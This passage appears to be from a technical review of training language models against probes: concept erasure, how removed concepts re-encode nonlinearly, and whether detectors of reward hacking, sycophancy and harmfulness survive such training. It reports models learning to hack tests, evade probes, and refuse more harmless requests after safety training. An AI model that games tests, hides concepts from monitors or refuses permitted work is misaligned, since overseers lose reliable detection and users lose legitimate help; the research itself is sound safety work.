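In the two-number example, $d = (2, 0)$, $\mu = (5, 4)$ and $g = (0.5, -0.5)$. For the hacked answer $(3, 1)$, $g \cdot (h - \mu) = 0.5$, so LEACE moves it to $(2, 1)$. For the honest answer $(1, 1)$, the value is −0.5, so it also moves to $(2, 1)$. The other two pairs meet at $(5, 4)$ and $(8, 7)$. Directional ablation along the difference of means also makes the groups identical here, but it sets the first number to zero for every answer. LEACE moves each answer by only 1 and keeps the unrelated variation.

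*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't extend to ranking, which the AUC measures, because a linear score can still help rank examples when the two groups have equal averages. For example, readings of −1, −1 and 2 have the same average as readings of 0, 0 and 0, but a random reading from the second group is higher than one from the first in two-thirds of the pairs. A larger gap in the guarantee is that it covers only linear classifiers.

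### A code that linear probes cannot read

Suppose a concept is present in the activations $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and absent in $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both groups average $(0, 0)$, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But the product of an activation's two coordinates is still 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it's absent.

A later layer can easily decode this code. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If one unit receives $x + y$ and another receives $-x - y$, their outputs add up to 2 for both points with the concept and to 0 for both points without it, so the concept is in linear form again at the next layer.

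The code also becomes visible within part of the data, because the second number alone reveals the concept among points whose first number is 1. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the same problem with occupations. Even when no linear classifier can detect gender across the whole dataset, one trained only on the nurses may still detect it. They therefore train each round's classifier on a single occupation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly imposes its constraint separately within each task category.

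Fel and colleagues found a code of this general kind in the bird model. They applied LEACE at block 9, an intermediate layer, while training the whole network. A newly trained linear probe for the background had an AUC of 59 at that layer, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 98. The two backgrounds had the same average activation, but their activations spread out around it in different directions. Later layers turned this back into a linear code, so linear probes could read the background again two layers on. With INLP and plain directional ablation, the original direction at block 9 also no longer detected the background, but a nonlinear probe did. The reliance penalties achieved higher worst-group accuracy at this layer than any of the three erasure methods.

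A nonlinear trace can exist even when training hasn't got around a constraint. After INLP had removed gender from the word vectors, a small neural network still recovered it with 85% accuracy, although nobody had trained the vectors further. Fel and colleagues show that a layer of ReLU units produces such traces even with random weights, because of how it mixes its inputs. Further training can strengthen the trace and cause a later layer to use it.

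### How fast a concept comes back

Fel and colleagues worked out the speed of re-encoding in a network with two linear layers. The network has learned to use a concept, and the trainer then removes the concept's direction between the layers and continues training. Let $x$ be the value of the concept in an input, $\delta$ the prediction error, and $u$ the part of the second layer's weights at right angles to the removed direction. The first layer writes the concept with a vector $W_x$, which changes at the rate

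$$\frac{dW_x}{dt} = -\,u\;\mathbb{E}[\delta x].$$

The old encoding gets no gradient, so it doesn't change. A new one grows along $u$, the direction through which the second layer reads the other features. Its speed depends on the size of $u$ and on the correlation between the error and the concept, $\mathbb{E}[\delta x]$. With a squared loss and a concept unrelated to the other features, this correlation equals $-\beta$ just after the removal, where $\beta$ is the weight that the best prediction gives to the concept. The network's use of the concept therefore starts to grow back at a rate of $\lVert u \rVert^2 \beta$.

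Neither factor depends on how much of the new encoding already exists, so its growth doesn't start slowly. The example with $b$ is a special case in which $\beta$ is 1 and the step size times $\lVert u \rVert^2$ is 0.5. Its steps shrink as the error does, so the first is the largest. In a deeper network with a residual stream, every layer before the removal receives a similar push to write the concept back.

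The second layer already reads its useful features along $u$, so the new encoding shares a direction with some of them. A trainer who finds the concept there and removes it again will also remove some useful information.

### Re-estimating the direction

One response is to recompute the direction regularly and update the constraint to match. Fel and colleagues did this in the bird model with the Gradient × Input penalty at the last layer, using the same 64 birds each time. When they recomputed the direction every 50 steps, average worst-group accuracy over ten seeds rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there.

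When updates were 500 or 5,000 steps apart, the model's reliance on the background grew back between them. Each update reduced it again, but the longer gaps led to larger temporary drops in accuracy and longer stretches without improvement. These comparisons make it unlikely that the gain at 50 steps came only from more training.

The theory explains why the interval between updates to the direction matters. Each update removes the rebuilt encoding, which raises the error and makes the encoding start growing again. The trainer has to update the direction faster than the concept can return. How quickly the concept returns depends on the learning rate and on how much the constraint adds to the task loss.

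Updating the removed direction as often as possible can cause a different problem. Fel and colleagues recomputed it at various intervals in a small network with a nonlinear layer on each side of the removal. The highest possible accuracy was 80.6% for a network that used the concept and 65.2% for one that didn't.

| | Every 20 steps or more | Every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the concept that a linear probe explained | 90–93% | at most 1.4% |
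| Task accuracy just after another removal | about 50% | 80% |

At the longer intervals, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the concept each time, and removing that encoding also removed useful features. At the shorter intervals, the network still used the concept almost as well as before, and a nonlinear probe could read it nearly perfectly, but a trainer who looked only at the linear probe would have thought it was gone.

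The nonlinear code grows slowly because an early layer has to write it and a later layer has to decode it, and neither change lowers the loss much without the other. In a second version of the experiment, with five seeds and updates every 20 steps, the networks at first rebuilt a linear encoding between updates, and each removal lowered their accuracy to about what was possible without the concept. By step 600 to 800, all five had switched to the nonlinear code, and another removal hardly affected them. A shorter experiment would have missed the switch, and evidently no fixed interval separates the two outcomes.

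When Fel and colleagues took out the nonlinear layer after the removal, the network could no longer use the code. But the repeated removals then destroyed its useful features too, and its accuracy fell to chance.

Their experiments with larger language models look more encouraging so far. In the sycophancy run, they recomputed the penalised direction every 10 steps, and it acquired a component at right angles to the original. That component stayed smaller than the original one and levelled off, and sycophancy didn't return over the 975 steps of training. In some runs of the experiment on harmful requests, they updated the probe after every step. A nonlinear probe then detected harmfulness only slightly better than a linear one, and the gap was about the same as in a run without the penalty. These runs were short, though, and the experiment with the small network showed that a nonlinear code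 can take a while to appear.

### When rerouting should be weak or strong

Whether the behaviour returns probably depends most on how much the constraint raises the loss or lowers the reward the model can reach. If the model can do equally well without the behaviour, the error that drives it to re-encode the behaviour soon disappears. The sycophancy experiment was close to this case, because the model fitted the preference data about as well with the reliance penalty as without it. The bird experiment was too, because the bird predicts the label as well as the background does. In the arithmetic game with the forbidden file, the model could earn full reward by always choosing the lowest number in the range.

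Wu and Tang's models had no such alternative on their harder LeetCode problems. Blocking a hacking direction there would prevent the models from earning a large reward, so training would probably push them strongly to find another way to hack until they got better at programming.

How a blocked concept returns also depends on whether honest features can substitute for it. Fel and colleagues analysed a simplified version of their linear model in which the concept is correlated with a useful feature. After the removal, the network quickly puts more weight on that feature and regains part of the concept, and only later shifts the weight back to the concept. With a correlation of 0.95, the network has recovered 98% of the lost performance when its reliance on the concept is back to 53% of the original level. With no correlation, reliance would have to return to 86% for the same recovery. Stopping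 early therefore preserves some of the removal's benefit when the concept is largely redundant, but very little otherwise.

This is consistent with BLOCK-EM, which worked for one epoch and then failed, though we can't tell from a simple linear model whether the cause was the same. The example still suggests that trainers should report the learning rate and how the behaviour changes over time. In the example with $b$, a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.5 gives 0.05, 0.10 and 0.14 over the first three steps, which might look like a successful constraint.

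Reinforcement learning adds another factor, because the model can only learn from the hacks it samples. Suppose a model hacks with probability $p$, and a hack earns $\Delta$ more than an honest attempt. In basic policy-gradient training, the average push on the log-odds of hacking is

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

This is zero at $p = 0$, whereas re-encoding in the linear model is fastest there. A constraint that stops every hack at the start of training could therefore keep working for a long time, even though hacking would still be rewarded.

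GRPO weakens this protection because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the push about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when the groups are large. At a hack rate of 0.1%, the push is about 250 times smaller than at 50% without this division, but only about 16 times smaller with it. A few hacks that get past the constraint could therefore spread quickly, after the constraint had seemed to work for a long time.

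### What the evidence implies for reward hacking

The bird experiment is most useful for showing where a concept can go. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly hacking would return in a language model that struggles with its task, because the bird model always had an equally good alternative and got a training signal from every image.

Emergent misalignment is a closer comparison, because it concerns a language model's behaviour under supervised fine-tuning. The training pressure in that case was probably slight, and the behaviour still returned within two epochs. A hack that earns a large reward should create more pressure, which is a reason to expect the behaviour to return faster in reinforcement learning once the model samples some hacks. The comparison doesn't hold if the constraint prevents the model from sampling any, because hacks that are never sampled can't be rewarded, whereas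 the fine-tuning data kept pushing the BLOCK-EM models towards misalignment at every step.

The direct evidence on reward hacking is mixed. Wu and Tang's models still hacked most of the test problems after training with the shortcut direction projected out of their rollouts, but the updates may have taught them to hack along that same direction rather than by another route. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, models restricted to five or ten trusted directions settled on the hack at about step 200, so even a constraint that blocks nearly every direction can leave room for a hack. In the arithmetic game, by contrast, Fel and colleagues trained for 150 updates with a penalty on the reward, and the model didn't go back to opening the file. By then, the direction of a newly trained probe had moved well away from the original, with an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.75, so a change in direction is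 a poor sign that the hack has returned.

The penalty in that game also changed the first premise of the rerouting argument, because a detected hack no longer raised the reward. Training then favours hacks that the detector misses, and Ward and colleagues saw a model learn one of these under a reward penalty.

Re-estimating the direction would be harder for reward hacking than for birds. The photographs of 64 birds on two backgrounds remain valid examples of the concept however the model changes. A trainer can use stored examples of hacking to find how the current model represents the old hacks, but those examples may not include a new kind that the model has since learned. To cover new kinds, the trainer would have to find and label more hacks during training, when the constraint may already have made the familiar ones rare.

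## Whether the behaviour can still be detected afterwards

After training with a hacking direction removed, a trainer needs to check both whether the model has stopped hacking and whether the original detector would still catch a hack. A drop in how often the detector flags the model doesn't answer either question.

Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. Before training, the model hacks in 400 of 1,000 rollouts, so the probe flags 360 hacks and 30 honest answers. After training, the probe flags only 50 of 1,000 rollouts. The model may have stopped hacking, since 5% of 1,000 honest answers is 50. But the model may also be hacking as often as before while the probe catches only 5% of the hacks, since 20 hacks and 30 honest answers also make 50.

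For some hacks, a trainer can check the behaviour without a detector. Fel and colleagues counted how often their model opened the forbidden file. Ward and colleagues caught the hacks that their monitor missed by running every solution through a second test function that the model couldn't edit. Whether a detector that reads activations still works after training matters most when no such check exists, as with deception or a loophole nobody has thought of.

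### Why training can spoil a detector

Training against a detector can lower its readings without reducing hacking, so a low reading is weaker evidence of good behaviour after such training than before it. Machine-learning researchers keep test data out of training for a similar reason.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models can learn to evade a detector used in their training and continue to misbehave. A similar problem can arise even if the detector's readings never enter the loss or the reward. Suppose a developer trains 20 models in the ordinary way and releases the one with the lowest average reading. If all 20 hack equally often, the developer has picked the model on which the detector works worst.

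### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a concept is still detectable depends on the detector. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, each keeping less of the original detector than the one before.

| Level | Detector | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged | The probe no longer reads the concept reliably, perhaps because the concept has moved |
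| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The layer has lost the concept or carries it in a nonlinear form |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer has lost the concept or carries it in a form too complex for this probe |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | The concept is hard to read at that layer too |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the prompt or the answer | The text doesn't reveal the concept to that model |

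In the bird experiment, LEACE made detection fail at levels 1 and 2 but not at levels 3 and 4, so a trainer who stopped at level 2 would have wrongly concluded that the background was gone.

A failure at level 3 is more informative near the end of a network. If a nonlinear probe is more powerful than all the remaining layers combined and can't detect the concept, those layers probably can't use it either. In the middle of a large language model, dozens of layers remain, and a small probe is less powerful than they are. A failure at any level could also mean only that the probe had too few training examples.

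Unlike the other levels, Level 5 uses another language model to check the trained model's answers instead of testing its activations. The other model may recognise a harmful answer whether or not the trained model represents the harm. This makes Level 5 a useful check on behaviour, but it can't show that the trained model's internals remain readable.

### Results for sycophancy and reward hacking

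In the sycophancy experiment by Fel and colleagues, the original direction's AUC as a detector fell from 98.1 to 93.1, but a new linear probe separated the two classes perfectly throughout training. They place this result between levels 1 and 2.

A five-point drop can matter in practice. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold wrongly flags 5% of ordinary answers, the detector goes from catching about 90% of sycophantic answers to catching about 67%. The new probe's perfect score is reassuring, but it also suggests that the test was easy.

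For reward hacking, Fel and colleagues used the arithmetic game with the forbidden file. They ran the original model's rollouts through the trained models at every tenth update and checked whether the original probe could still distinguish forbidden tool calls from permitted ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of call, so guessing scores 50%.

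The original probe started at 98%. It fell to 57% by update 150 when gradients flowed through its score, but stayed at 87–90% in the versions without those gradients. A new linear probe reached 97–98% at every checkpoint, even where the original had nearly stopped working. Peeking was almost eliminated in all these versions, so the behaviour did not show how much the original probe had degraded.

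Balanced accuracy may exaggerate the damage because it depends on the probe's threshold. If training lowered every reading by the same amount, the probe would rank the calls exactly as before, but they might all fall on the same side of the old threshold, giving a balanced accuracy of 50%. Resetting the threshold would then restore the probe's accuracy. Such a shift doesn't affect the AUC, which Fel and colleagues used for sycophancy and harmfulness.

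Using old rollouts keeps the text constant, so any change in the readings comes from the model. But the test then contains only hacks that the original model would write, so it doesn't show whether the probe, old or new, would detect a new hack that the model learned during training.

### The harmfulness experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from two studies of harmful requests. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes alone could make a model safer. The study started with Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. Both models comply with harmful requests.

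At each step, the model wrote answers and a probe gave every token a score $z$, with positive values indicating harm. Training minimised the average of

$$\max(0,\ 1 + z),$$

along with a KL term that kept the model close to its starting point on harmless instructions. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and a token with a score of −1 or less adds nothing. The score was attached, so gradients flowed through it.

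When the probe stayed fixed, this loss fell to zero while harmfulness remained above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Libon and colleagues updated the probe after every step, harmfulness fell much further, but the models almost never refused outright. When a user asked the Llama model for a tutorial on making a bomb, it said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially Mistral's, were garbled.

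Libon and colleagues then fitted new linear probes for harmfulness to the trained models. These had AUCs of 85 to 90, compared with 88 and 89 on the starting models. With 250 test examples of each class, each AUC has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so there is little sign that detection got worse. They also used the method to make Qwen3-14B more honest. Its score on a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New linear probes for dishonesty still had AUCs of 98 to 99.

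They conclude that it is possible to train against probes and still be able to monitor the model, but their evidence for this is at level 2. Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with the same models and training data, and also tested the original probe. Its AUC fell from 87 to between 58 and 64 within 50 updates, whether or not the probe used in training was updated. A new linear probe still reached an AUC of 84 to 86.

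If the original probe's scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 5% of safe answers would catch about half of the harmful answers before training and about a tenth afterwards. Catching half is already poor for a safety monitor, so "still detectable" is a fairly weak claim in this experiment.

When Fel and colleagues used the same probe to calculate a reward, with no gradient through its score, its AUC stayed at 84 to 86. In a more direct test of the gradient's effect, they started with a method that lowers harmfulness using scores from a frozen copy. The original probe then had an AUC of 82 in Mistral and 84 in Llama. Adding a loss that sent gradients through the probe reduced these to 67 and 74. This is good evidence that the gradient through the score causes much of the drop in AUC, though they ran each setting only once.

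The probe became less accurate with further training. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, its AUC in Mistral was 30, meaning it usually rated harmful answers as safer than safe ones. New linear probes, however, had AUCs of 83 to 87 across the layers.

A developer could not have avoided the problem by keeping an original probe from another layer as an independent check either, even if nobody had trained against it. Training acted on layer 19, but original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient passes back through all the earlier layers.

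### A direction can move without breaking the detector

A trainer can't tell that a detector has failed just by checking how far the concept's direction has turned. In the harmfulness experiment, the difference of means turned by up to 62° when gradients flowed through the probe. But it also turned by about 50° in Mistral when the reward was read from a frozen copy, and the original probe still had an AUC of 84 in that case.

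This can happen in the earlier two-number example, where hacking added $(2, 0)$ to an activation and the probe subtracted the second number from the first. Suppose that after training, hacking adds $(1, -1)$ instead. The difference of means has turned by 45°, but the probe still gives 2 for hacked answers and 0 for honest ones, since $1 - (-1) = 2$. The detector therefore has to be tested on labelled examples, because the angle doesn't show whether it still works.

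### New probes need labelled examples

In all these experiments, a new linear probe could recover the concept. This is encouraging, but the researchers already had labelled examples to fit the probe. Libon and colleagues reused the same 1,500 answers, half of them harmful, for every update. Their labels, like those on the bird photographs, stay correct however the model changes.

Fresh examples of the trained model's misbehaviour are harder to get. Suppose the model now hacks in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts. To collect 100 hacks for training a new probe, a developer would have to inspect about 100,000 rollouts by some other method. If that method is reliable, the developer may hardly need the probe. If it misses a certain kind of hack, the probe will probably miss it too, because its training data will include those hacks labelled as honest.

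Stored examples are also a fairly easy test. A language model that understands text well can probably tell a harmful answer from a safe one, whoever wrote it, and a new probe can pick up that distinction. The probe's success shows that training hasn't erased the model's ability to recognise harm, but it is weaker evidence that a probe would detect the model's own intention to do harm. If a model behaves well only because it believes someone is watching, the text of its answers can't be used to label examples for the probe.

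It matters if the original probe stops working, even when a new probe would work, because fitting a new one requires new labels. A developer who doesn't notice the failure will also keep trusting the original probe's readings.

### The dispute over training on internals

Some people in AI safety think developers shouldn't train on a model's internals at all. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's output, and not on the techniques they use to analyse how the model produced it, because they need those techniques to detect misbehaviour. He says that training on them teaches the model to defeat them, so developers lose sight of the model's thinking where they most need to see it.

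Mowshowitz applies the rule broadly. If a monitor's findings influence any model in any way, even by prompting developers to fix a loophole, he counts that as training pressure. He also expects incentives to favour training on the detector, because it makes a model look better right away while other people bear much of the long-term harm.

His evidence comes from OpenAI's work on chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. A chain of thought is part of the model's output, so results about it may not carry over to activations. But the argument about selection applies to both. The collapse of the original probe in the harmfulness experiment is the kind of failure he predicted.

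Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has worked on such methods, responds to this position in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training optimises for some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. He adds that some requirements, such as that a model do the right thing for the right reason, may be much easier to state in terms of internals. He also doubts that the check is as useful as critics assume, because he doesn't yet trust any existing lie detector.

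One reader of Nanda's post objected that Nanda had missed the main point, which is to keep a detector out of training. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the activations, but if they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no earlier stage to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools. If training breaks linear probes, nonlinear ones may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

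In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), co-founder Tom McGrath similarly proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, while a developer who tests a model once before release can use slower and more thorough ones. McGrath concedes that naive training against a probe ruins the probe. But when Goodfire trained a model to hallucinate less, using a reward from a probe on a frozen copy of the model, the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

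McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical for now. He also acknowledges that the tools can differ only so much, since many of them share assumptions about how models represent concepts. The failure of the old probes at other layers illustrates the risk that different tools can fail together. A developer would therefore need to show that the testing tools keep working on models trained with the other set.

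Fel and colleagues, with McGrath among the senior authors, also reply to the critics that researchers can study, and perhaps control, a failure whose forms they can list and detect. In their experiments, a concept escaped the original probe by moving, becoming nonlinear or disappearing from the layer, and a detector at a suitable level could still find it in the first two cases. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning legible, so avoiding training on internals would not be enough to keep monitoring safe.

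Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their list covers only the forms they have found. They say a model might also spread a concept over several layers or tokens, or combine it with other features in more complicated ways, and that results at the largest scale are still unknown. Much of the evidence on this side comes from a company that develops these methods, although Libon and colleagues, who work at universities and research institutes, reached a similar conclusion about new probes.

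The defenders also disagree about which methods are risky. Nanda worries most about retraining the probe regularly, because he expects this to produce models that no simple probe can read. A frozen probe would concern him less, since a developer could probably fit a new one afterwards. In Libon and colleagues' experiment, however, the frozen probe didn't make the model safe, while the updated one did, and harmfulness could still be read from the model. Fel and colleagues' small network supports Nanda's worry, because it developed a nonlinear code under frequent updates. It would take longer runs on large models to tell which result is more typical.

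A strict ban would also rule out methods that put much less pressure on the detector. GRAFT, for instance, doesn't use the monitor to set the reward, so a hack that escapes the monitor gets no more reward than one it catches. Mowshowitz would still count this as pressure. But he also calls the pressure a detector can supply precious and says to use it wisely, which suggests limiting it rather than banning it. If so, the disagreement is largely about how quickly each method makes the detector less effective, which researchers can measure.

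The disagreement is also about what developers will do in the meantime. The same reader expects AI companies to adopt any technique that seems to solve reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it hides the problem. Nanda replied that outsiders could easily test this, but that they would have to show either that the technique had failed to change the behaviour or that it had broken a useful detector. For a fair test, one team could train models with a known loophole and an internal penalty, and a second team could try to work out which models still hack, using only tools kept out of training.

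## What removal costs in capability

Removing a direction can make a model worse in three ways. The model may do worse at its training task, for example by solving fewer programming problems. It may lose general ability, such as arithmetic or the ability to answer unrelated questions coherently. Or it may lose a concept it needs to behave well, such as the concept of deception, which it uses to spot scams. Most experiments measure the first effect, some the second, and hardly any the third.

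### How much of a useful direction goes too

Ablating a direction $v$ also removes part of every direction that isn't at right angles to it. Let $u$ be a unit vector for a useful concept, and let $c = u \cdot v$ be the cosine between the two. If an activation contains only the useful concept, with strength $s$, then ablation changes it from $su$ to $s(u - cv)$, and its reading along $u$ becomes

$$s\,(1 - c^2).$$

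With $v = (1, 0)$, $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $s = 5$, the activation is $(3, 4)$. Ablation turns it into $(0, 4)$, and the reading along $u$ falls from 5 to 3.2, a loss of 36%. A later layer can partly make up for this by reading only the second number and multiplying it by 1.25, but that also multiplies any noise in that number.

Removing a direction erases 1% of another direction's squared length if the cosine between them is 0.1, 25% if it is 0.5 and 81% if it is 0.9. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so removing one direction should barely affect unrelated abilities, but it could damage related ones. For example, noticing that a test can be overwritten and deciding to overwrite it may well have similar directions.

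Losses add up when a trainer removes several directions. If 20 directions at right angles to each other each have a cosine of 0.2 with $u$, removing them all takes away 80% of $u$'s squared length.

Fel and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in their sycophancy experiment by comparing the sycophancy direction with the average difference in activations between preferred and rejected answers, a rough measure of what the model can learn from the preference data. The cosine similarity stayed below 0.097 throughout training, so even full ablation would have removed less than 1% of that average difference. This helps explain why the model could learn from the data without relying on sycophancy, although the direction could still overlap heavily with a particular skill.

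### Training without the loophole

A model that learns to hack stops learning the task and may get worse at it. An intervention that prevents some of the hacking can therefore seem to add ability if the baseline is a model that hacks freely. The fair baseline is a model trained the same way but without the loophole.

The model's performance before training is also useful to know. Wong and colleagues report test performance before training, after training without the loophole, and after unmonitored training with it. Suppose a model solves 10% of problems before training, 20% after training without the loophole, and 5% after unmonitored training with it. If an intervention raises that 5% to 12%, the model solves more than twice as many problems as it would without the intervention, but it has gained only 2 of the 10 percentage points it would have gained from training without the loophole.

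Wu and Tang trained their models with and without the loophole. The table gives Phi-4-mini's pass rates on LeetCode and HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The model couldn't edit the tests in any of these evaluations.

| Intervention | LeetCode, loophole in training | LeetCode, no loophole | HumanEval, loophole in training | HumanEval, no loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 15.2% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
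| Projection during rollouts | 6.1% | 12.6% | 60.9% | 65.2% |
| Additive penalty | 4.2% | 12.7% | 58.9% | 65.2% |
| Judge's penalty | 8.1% | 15.0% | 61.2% | 67.7% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 12.0% | 15.0% | 65.2% | 67.8% |

With the loophole open, projecting out the shortcut direction raised the LeetCode pass rate from 1.2% to 6.1%, still 9.1 points below the 15.2% baseline. The runs without the loophole suggest that most of this gap, about 6.5 points, came from hacking that the projection didn't prevent, and the other 2.6 from the projection itself. For the multiplicative form of Advantage Modification, the same calculation gives 3.0 points for the remaining hacking and 0.2 for the method.

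Even the 2.6 points may be noise, because Wu and Tang say that the differences between methods when the loophole is absent are within sampling variance. On a test of 200 problems, for example, a pass rate of 15% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Llama-3.2-3B showed almost no loss on LeetCode, where it scored 6.8% without an intervention, 6.6% with projection and 6.8% with the multiplicative penalty. On HumanEval it did slightly better with projection than without it.

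It is also odd that the multiplicative penalty had a higher pass rate than the additive one (15.0% compared with 12.7%), because its formula should interfere more with honest learning. Even when no rollout is a hack, some have above-average readings along the shortcut direction. The multiplicative formula would reverse the rewards of correct solutions among them, while the additive one would barely change the rewards of those just above the average. Either the difference in pass rates is due to chance or the code differed from the formula.

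A stronger additive penalty caused visible harm. The pass rate after training with the loophole peaked at a penalty strength of 2 and was lower at 5. At a strength of 5, an honest solution whose reading is one standard deviation above the group's average loses 5 points, more than the 3.5 it earned.

Wu and Tang also report that, with the loophole open in training, the multiplicative penalty raised the LeetCode pass rate from 11.5% to 20.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 14.0% to 24.5% for Qwen3-8B. They give no results for these models trained without the loophole, so the gains show that the penalty was better than letting the models hack, but not how much capability, if any, it removed.

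Fel and colleagues compare the reliance penalty with training on balanced data, using chest X-rays. In their training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the drain. On the worst combination of lung condition and drain, a classifier with ordinary training was 33.3% accurate, while one trained on balanced data was 56.0% accurate. Several versions of the reliance penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result, even when they penalised eight directions instead of one. The test had only 25 patients in each combination, so the standard error is about 10 percentage points.

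### What GRAFT loses with the deleted adapter

Ward and colleagues found that GRAFT improved performance on their arithmetic puzzle, but their baselines don't include training on the puzzle with the loophole closed. Two of the three runs without any intervention collapsed, so that baseline is easy to beat. When they made hacking impossible on half of the training prompts, every method reached about the same honest solve rate. GRAFT's advantage over the weaker methods may therefore come mostly from giving the model a chance to learn the task when it would otherwise learn to hack instead.

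They also tested the models trained on the puzzle on two sets of programming problems.

| Training | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.5% | 28.7% |
| Puzzle, no intervention | 44.6% | 19.5% |
| Puzzle, preventative steering | 36.3% | 19.0% |
| Puzzle, reward penalty | 70.7% | 25.5% |
| Puzzle, GRAFT | 68.9% | 31.3% |
| LeetCode only | 75.1% | 46.4% |

The LeetCode-only model was trained far more on programming, so its lead doesn't measure how much GRAFT reduces capability. The other figures don't measure ability alone, because the models could edit the tests here too, and a model that hacks a problem may never attempt a real solution.

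Hacking probably can't explain all of preventative steering's drop on HumanEval. The model scored 24 points below the starting model and hacked 18% of the problems, so about 6 points of the drop would remain even if it could have solved every problem it hacked. That remainder is smaller than the standard error of 7 points, so it is only weak evidence that adding a hacking direction throughout training damaged the model's programming ability.

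Testing the same model before and after deleting the forget adapter gives the clearest measure of how removal in GRAFT affects capability. On the programming problems in the table, deletion slightly improved performance. But in four variants with less familiar prompts, where the adapter caused little extra hacking, deletion lowered performance by 3 to 7 points. The adapter that Ward and colleagues deleted evidently contained some of what the model had learned about programming.

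Even with a weaker monitor, GRAFT often did worse than a reward penalty at the tasks in the toy environments. Using GRAFT there trades some task performance for less undetected hacking. Deng and colleagues' gradient projection has a related tradeoff, since allowing more trusted directions gives the model more room to learn both the task and the hack.

### BLOCK-EM's effect on task and coherence

Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured the side effects of BLOCK-EM, the penalty on SAE latents, and averaged them over six kinds of bad data. When the penalty was strong enough to reduce emergent misalignment by 93%, the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. Performance on the intended task fell by 4.14% in relative terms, which would lower a 70% success rate on test prompts to about 67%.

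Capability fell further as the penalty got stronger. At the strongest setting on financial advice, 2.8% of the answers were misaligned and 12% were incoherent, a category that also includes absurd and off-topic answers. Together that makes 14.8% bad answers, compared with at least 40% without the penalty.

Penalising more latents generally reduced task performance, as expected when directions overlap. However, penalising one set of 42 latents reduced misalignment by about 97% and raised task performance by 40% on average. An average of relative changes can be misleading when one domain starts from a low base. For example, the average increase would also be 40% if performance rose from 5% to 17% in one domain and stayed the same in the other five.

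The task in all of these experiments was to give bad advice or write insecure code. Removing the unwanted behaviour while keeping 96% of that ability takes precision, because the two are so similar. But the 96% figure doesn't show whether the model kept its ability at mathematics or honest programming, and each domain had only 30 to 100 test prompts.

### Concepts the model still needs

A general score can hide a loss in one area. In the harmfulness experiment by Fel and colleagues, the two models were trained with the difference of means read from a frozen copy. Their scores on a general measure of usefulness were then 98% and 104% of the originals, but they refused more harmless requests from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

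| Safe prompts answered | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to choose the checkpoint | 98% | 80% | 98% | 86% |
| Other prompts | 91% | 67% | 89% | 81% |

Fel and colleagues only considered checkpoints that answered at least 80% of the first group, so Mistral's 80% is the lowest score it could have had. It answered only two-thirds of the prompts they hadn't used to choose the checkpoint. DPO with preferences based on a judge's harmfulness ratings left Mistral answering 92% of the first group, but was less effective at reducing harmfulness, with a score of 0.25 instead of 0.01.

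The models still had the concept of harm, which the original probe detected about as well as before, but they had become too ready to refuse. A trainer who checked only whether the concept could still be detected would have missed this.

The sycophancy experiment has a similar gap. Its main test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score. General benchmarks wouldn't reveal this problem either, because nobody disputes the model's answers in them. A simple additional test would check whether the model accepts a user's correction when its first answer was wrong.

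For reward hacking, the equivalent test would be asking the trained model to find loopholes in someone else's tests. A model that has stopped exploiting loopholes is more useful if it can still point them out. In the arithmetic game, probes could still detect hacking from the activations, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that the model would use that information in a code review.

### Small models and narrow tests

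The best evidence that models keep their general ability comes from the sycophancy experiment, where models with 7 to 32 billion parameters kept nearly all of their gains on six benchmarks, including school mathematics and general reasoning. When Fel and colleagues copied layers from the penalised 7B model into the ordinary one, the average score stayed within 0.6 points of ordinary DPO, whichever layers they copied.

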